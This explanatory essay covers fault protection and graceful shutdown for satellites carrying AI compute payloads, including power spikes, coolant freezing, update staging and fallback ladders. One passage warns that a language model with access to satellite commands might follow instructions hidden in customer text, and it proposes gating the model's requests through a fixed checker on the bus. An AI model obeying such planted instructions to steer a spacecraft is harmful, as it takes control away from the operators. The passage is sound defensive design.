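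How much can be learned from the early stages depends on how many satellites are in the trial and how long it runs. As with Remote Agent's 300 hours of testing, $N$ satellite-days without a failure rule out only failure rates above about $3/N$ per day. The table treats failures as independent.

| Satellites with the update | Days without a failure | Failures a day still possible in a fleet of 1,000 |
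|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 214 |
| 10 | 14 | 21 |
| 100 | 14 | 2 |

Testing an update on one satellite for two weeks can therefore catch only gross errors. Including more satellites at each stage helps, but not much with errors that depend on the date. Software with OneWeb's leap-year error could have passed every stage of an update in the spring and still failed on every satellite on 31 December. An error that depends on the angle of the Sun may also take a full year to appear. Operators can look for such errors in a simulator by running the clock forward and replaying past storms.

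Staging also delays good updates. A fix for a security hole or a dangerous bug reaches the last satellites weeks late, and in the meantime the operators have to run two versions that may respond differently to the same warning. They may skip stages for an urgent fix, even though they have had the least time to test it.

A backup of a different design protects against errors that staging misses. The simplest backup is the previous network, but it may share any error older than the last update. Several networks trained from different starting points would vary somewhat more, although they would still have learned from the same simulator, and InnoCube's wheels behaved in ways that its simulator did not include. A conventional controller that another team has written from the laws of motion is less likely to fail in the same conditions, provided it doesn't get sensor readings or orbit data through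 the same faulty software.

Operators would have to write, test and update a second system that they will rarely use, so its faults could go unnoticed. Hitomi's fatal thruster settings lay unused in such a system. Operators can reduce that risk by always flying a small, changing share of the fleet on the backup. This tests the backup in real conditions every day, and means some satellites are already running it when the network fails on the others.

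## How should an orbital compute node shut down or degrade?

An orbital compute node should shut down its computing in stages, and its bus should survive with the AI processors switched off. Ordinary safe mode turns off payloads, which has little effect on the bus of most satellites. But on a large compute node, the payload uses most of the power and produces most of the heat, so switching it off can disturb the bus.

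### What is flying and what is planned?

In October 2026, Google launched the first satellite for Project Suncatcher, its plan for data centres in orbit. Google built it with the Earth-imaging company Planet (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). 凤凰网's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026) reports that the satellite can generate only about 1 kilowatt and that heat limits each chip run to about 20 minutes. The team spent about three weeks switching on and checking subsystems before sending the first prompt. The language model on board, Gemma 4, has since written poems and reported on the payload's technical state.

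Starcloud, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, put one of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips in orbit in November 2025. 凤凰网 reports that Starcloud ran an earlier Gemma model a month later and trained a very small language model on Shakespeare. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, describes plans for up to 88,000 satellites with about 20 gigawatts of computing in total, or roughly 230 kilowatts each. In China, ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025.

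SpaceX's planned satellite, AI1, has a wingspan of 70 metres. SpaceX's *STARMIND* lists an average of 120 kilowatts for computing and a peak of 150, with production starting as soon as late 2027. Each satellite is roughly equivalent to one rack of AI servers and will fly at 600 kilometres, according to TechSpot (2026). On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer it is designing with SpaceX for these satellites. It holds 72 GPUs and should launch in 2027, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy* (2026).

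On its AI1 page, SpaceX promises to prioritise safety but says nothing about fault protection. Google's *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025) mentions work on communication, radiation, and the design and control of satellite clusters, but not fault protection. There is a much fuller account of a far smaller computer, the NVIDIA Jetson on the Aerospace Corporation's Edge Node Lite.

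### A bus that can lose its payload

The main design choice is to have the bus carry everything the satellite needs to survive, so that the satellite can lose the compute payload at any moment. The bus then needs its own processor, radio, sensors and heaters, and a switch that can cut the payload's power without any action by the payload. Edge Node Lite's satellite works largely this way. Its safe mode turns off the payloads and idles the electronics. It also disables the scheduler so that a stored experiment can't start again before operators have looked at the problem.

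SpaceX says AI1 will accept compute modules from any supplier. Protection inside the modules may differ between suppliers, so the bus shouldn't rely on it and has to enforce its own limits on how much current a module draws, how fast that current changes and how much heat the module gives off.

Even with these limits, the bus and payload may share a power supply, a cooling system and data links, any of which can carry a fault from one to the other.

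### Thirty seconds of training

Lupu and colleagues found a problem with Edge Node Lite's power supply before launch. When they ran their training program on an engineering model, the Jetson suddenly lost power after about 30 seconds. The average load was acceptable, but training also drew very short spikes of current that the satellite's power system could not support, and the voltage fell below the 12 volts the Jetson needed.

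The voltage falls because every power supply has some resistance. If the supply provides $V_0$ with nothing connected and has a resistance $R$, a computer that draws a current $I$ receives

$$V = V_0 - IR.$$

In an invented example, the supply provides 12.5 volts and has a resistance of 0.15 ohms.

| Load | Current (amperes) | Voltage at the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Steady stress test | 1.6 | 12.26 |
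| Training, on average | 1.2 | 12.32 |
| Training, during a spike | 4 | 11.90 |

The average training current could double without causing trouble, but a single spike cuts the computer off.

The team had earlier tested power and heat by making the GPU multiply matrices in an endless loop. That test used more power on average than training did, but it didn't produce the same spikes. The team solved the problem by switching the Jetson from its 20-watt mode to its 15-watt mode, which changes the clock speeds of the processor, GPU and memory. This avoided the brief spikes but made the Jetson somewhat slower all the time.

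A realistic stress test should run the actual flight program on the flight power system, with the battery low and everything else that might be running at the same time switched on. It should include sudden starts and stops. Engineers also need to measure the current often enough to capture the spikes. Edge Node Lite recorded its GPU's load once a second, which is too slow.

A cap on clock speeds keeps ordinary jobs within the limit, but a software fault can remove the cap, so the bus also needs an electronic current limiter to cut off the payload before the bus voltage drops too far. If the flight computer shares the payload's supply with no limiter between them, a spike in the payload's current can restart the flight computer too.

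Larger nodes can have larger power spikes because many chips work on one job in sync. Suppose each of 72 chips spends a tenth of its time drawing 500 watts more than its base load. Spikes at random times would rarely add more than about 7.5 kilowatts, but if all the chips spiked together they would add 36 kilowatts, enough to take AI1 from its average load past its peak.

Switching off a large payload causes the opposite problem. AI1's solar panels could suddenly have 120 kilowatts available and almost nothing drawing it. The power system must disconnect most of the panels quickly enough to keep the voltage from surging.

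### The radiator keeps cooling

A radiator continues to give off heat after the chips have stopped producing it. If it normally gives off $P_0$ at a temperature $T_0$, in kelvins, its temperature $T$ after a shutdown follows

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q - P_0\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right)^4,$$

where $Q$ is the heat that still reaches it and $C$ is the energy needed to warm the radiator and its coolant by one degree.

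Suppose a radiator gives off 120 kilowatts at 57°C, and after the shutdown it receives only 12 kilowatts from the bus, the Earth and the Sun. If its heat capacity $C$ is 500 kilojoules per degree, it cools to 0°C in about seven minutes and to −78°C in about an hour. Ammonia, which the International Space Station uses as a coolant, freezes at −78°C. If nothing changed, the radiator would settle at about −87°C. The coolant could therefore freeze before the next pass, leaving operators unable to restart the computers on an otherwise healthy satellite.

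The bus could close a valve to keep the coolant near the chips away from the radiator, then warm only that smaller loop of coolant. Closing the valve takes very little power, and this would be better than heating the radiator, which would take another 44 kilowatts to hold at 0°C. The bus must control the valve itself because the payload is off.

Small satellites can have a milder version of the same problem. Edge Node Lite's Jetson passes its heat to the satellite's wall. If engineers measure battery temperatures only while a payload like this is running, they may fit heaters that are too weak for a long safe mode with the payload off.

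Some shutdowns may be routine, because a satellite in a Sun-synchronous orbit, which keeps the same angle to the Sun all year, can still pass through the Earth's shadow. SpaceX advertises continuous sunlight in such an orbit, but at 600 kilometres, even a satellite that follows the line between day and night spends up to about 20 minutes of each orbit in shadow for part of the year. Running AI1's computers at average power for that long would require a 40 kilowatt-hour battery. If a company leaves out such a battery to save mass, it has to slow the chips or switch them off on every orbit in that season. This would reduce computing time, but it would also test the valves, heaters and restart procedure many times a day.

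### Shared links and a model with commands

AI1 is meant to send its results by laser through the Starlink network. If the bus sends its telemetry through a router inside the payload, a payload fault can cut off operators just when they need to intervene. Even a healthy payload's results can crowd out telemetry on a shared link. The bus needs its own low-rate radio and a reserved share of any faster link.

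Giving a model access to the satellite's commands breaches the separation more seriously. On Edge Node Lite, software on the Jetson can request an attitude by specifying a place on Earth, an orientation or a point in the camera's picture. A company could give a language model similar access, or let it schedule jobs, which would determine when the chips draw power and give off heat. Language models also add a risk that InnoCube's small network doesn't have, because a customer's text can contain instructions that the model may follow.

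Letting a model read telemetry is much safer. A wrong payload report from Gemma 4 may mislead Google's engineers, but it can't turn the satellite. The bus could send telemetry to the model over a one-way connection. If the model must also make requests, a fixed program on the bus should accept only a short list, such as starting, slowing or stopping a job, and check each request against the current power and temperature limits. An attitude request needs a check on the target itself, which Edge Node Lite lacked.

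### A ladder of fallbacks

The ladder below is a design based on evidence from flights and ground tests, not an industry standard. It follows JPL's rule of trying the mildest remedy first.

| Fallback | Trigger | What users lose | Who may restore full service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the job | A crash, an error signal or two runs that disagree | Usually seconds | Software, for a set number of tries |
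| Reload verified weights | A failed checksum or a wrong answer to a test input | Seconds to minutes, and confidence in recent answers | Software, once the test inputs pass |
| Use a smaller model or fixed rules | Reloading fails, or power or cooling runs short | Accuracy, or some kinds of task | Software, after tests pass and margins hold for a set time |
| Move the work to another satellite | The node can't do the job well enough | Transfer time and unsaved work | The fleet's scheduler, after the node passes a full test |
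| Switch the payload off | Excess current, low voltage, a temperature limit or no signal from the payload | All computing on that node | Operators, unless the shutdown was planned |
| Enter satellite safe mode | A bus fault, such as a drained battery or lost attitude | Everything except survival and contact | Operators |

A satellite shouldn't always work through these fallbacks in order. A short circuit in the payload, for example, requires an immediate shutdown. The bus must therefore control payload shutdown and safe mode, while software on the payload or on the ground can handle the milder ones.

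Suppose a flipped bit in a stored weight makes a fire-detection model miss every fire. Retrying the job repeats the error. To catch such faults, the node tests the model every ten minutes on a stored picture of a known fire. If the model misses the fire, the node reloads the weights from a copy that the running software can't change. Reloading 30 gigabytes of weights at 2 gigabytes a second takes 15 seconds. If the model then detects the test fire, the node reprocesses the pictures taken since the last test passed before the reload, so it must keep them until then.

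Edge Node Lite's microcontroller can also signal the Jetson to restore its file system to a snapshot from the time of launch. This reset clears software faults, but it normally also discards anything uploaded or trained since then. An operator that updates its models often should keep a newer verified copy too.

The number of retries should depend on the cause. If Edge Node Lite had restarted its training program automatically after each power loss, the program would probably have cut the power again about 30 seconds later. After an unexplained loss of power, a node should restart the job only at a lower clock speed, or leave it for operators. Moving the job to another satellite could be worse than restarting it, because it could shut down one satellite after another, so the fleet's scheduler should hold back any job that was running during an unexplained shutdown.

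The receiving satellites also need spare capacity. If ten nodes each run at 95 percent of capacity and one stops, the other nine would have to run at almost 106 percent, so operators should decide in advance which work to drop. When one fault stops much of the fleet, there may be nowhere to move the work.

### Time to save the work

A payload may need time to stop cleanly. In ground tests, Lupu and colleagues found that closing a 5-gigabyte recording took about ten minutes if the software had to compress it. The delay risked leaving the recording's database half-written, which would have made the data hard to recover. They turned off compression during recording and compressed the files later. They also chose a file system that writes a new copy of data before it releases the old one, so sudden power loss is less likely to damage stored files.

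An overheating chip must be shut down in less than ten minutes. The bus could warn the payload, give it, say, 30 seconds to save its work, and then cut the power even if it hasn't finished. For a short circuit, the bus should cut the power at once.

Training jobs can run for weeks, so they save their progress at intervals. If each save takes a time $\delta$, the saves come every $\tau$ and unplanned shutdowns come every $M$ on average, the share of time lost is about

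$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M},$$

which is smallest when $\tau = \sqrt{2\delta M}$. With a two-minute save and one shutdown a day, the best interval is 76 minutes, and the job loses about 5 percent of its time.

Saving a model doesn't help if it is already wrong. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* warns that many radiation failures could go unnoticed until the end of a months-long training run. It argues that an orbital data centre without hardened chips would need three identical systems running in parallel, which means launching three copies of every chip.

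This seems excessive for answering prompts, because a node can detect many errors with fewer resources and run the job again. The objection is stronger for training. Google measured the rate of silent errors on its own chip in a proton beam, and at that rate a node with 72 chips would make one about every 14 hours. Many of these errors might not matter to the finished model, but no one has run a large training job in orbit long enough to find out.

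### A safe satellite and a missed fire

Switching off the payload can save the satellite but leave users without results they rely on. NVIDIA names disaster response among the uses of its space computers. Suppose a fire service depends on one satellite that passes over a forest twice a day. If the payload stays off for 56 hours, the average recovery time in the deep-space record, the service gets no results from four or five passes. A fire that starts after the first of these could spread for two days before the satellite detects it.

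An alert service that is switched off looks just like one that has found no fires. The bus should therefore send a short notice whenever the payload is off, and every report should list the areas the model examined and when. The fire service would then know when to send an aircraft or consult another satellite.

A fixed rule can keep part of the fire-detection service going while the AI chips are off. The simplest rule would flag any spot in a thermal image above a set temperature. It would raise false alarms over factories and sunlit rock and miss some small fires, but it could run on a slow processor with its own power switch. In safe mode, this processor would have to stop too.

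Operators of an important service may want to relax the shutdown limits during a bad fire season, as a mission team might for an orbit insertion. But if covering a few more passes ruins the satellite's power system, the satellite can't cover any later ones.

A second satellite is a better way to keep the service available. If one node is out of service 2 percent of the time, its users lose service for about 175 hours a year. With two such nodes that fail independently and can each handle the full workload, users lose service for about 3.5 hours a year. The second satellite should run a different model or the fixed rule, so that one software fault doesn't stop both.

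### Hardware that no one can repair

A technician can replace a failed chip in a data centre on the ground. Big Think notes that very few satellites have been repairable in orbit since the Space Shuttle stopped flying. Scientific American reports that orbital data centres would need new chips every five to six years, which probably means new satellites.

A node should therefore be able to keep working as its parts fail. Suppose each of its 72 chips has a 3 percent chance of failing permanently each year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them still work after one year is 11 percent, so a node that needs every chip would probably stop within months. A node that needs only 64 would last about four years on average. Software can take a suspect chip out of use, but it should keep testing the chip after later power cycles, because some radiation faults clear when the power goes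 off. Operators should decide when to retire the chip permanently.

The fallbacks also need working hardware. Reloading verified weights requires a working drive, and Edge Node Lite's drive had an estimated 5 percent chance of failing permanently each year. Over five years, the chance of losing a single drive is 22 percent, but if a node carries two, the chance of losing both is only about 5 percent.

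The payload's power switch can stick closed, which leaves the bus unable to cut off a dangerous payload, or stick open, which ends the computing for good. Putting two switches in series makes it more likely that the bus can cut the power, but it also doubles the number of switches that could stick open. Four switches, arranged as two such pairs in parallel, can tolerate any one switch sticking open or closed.
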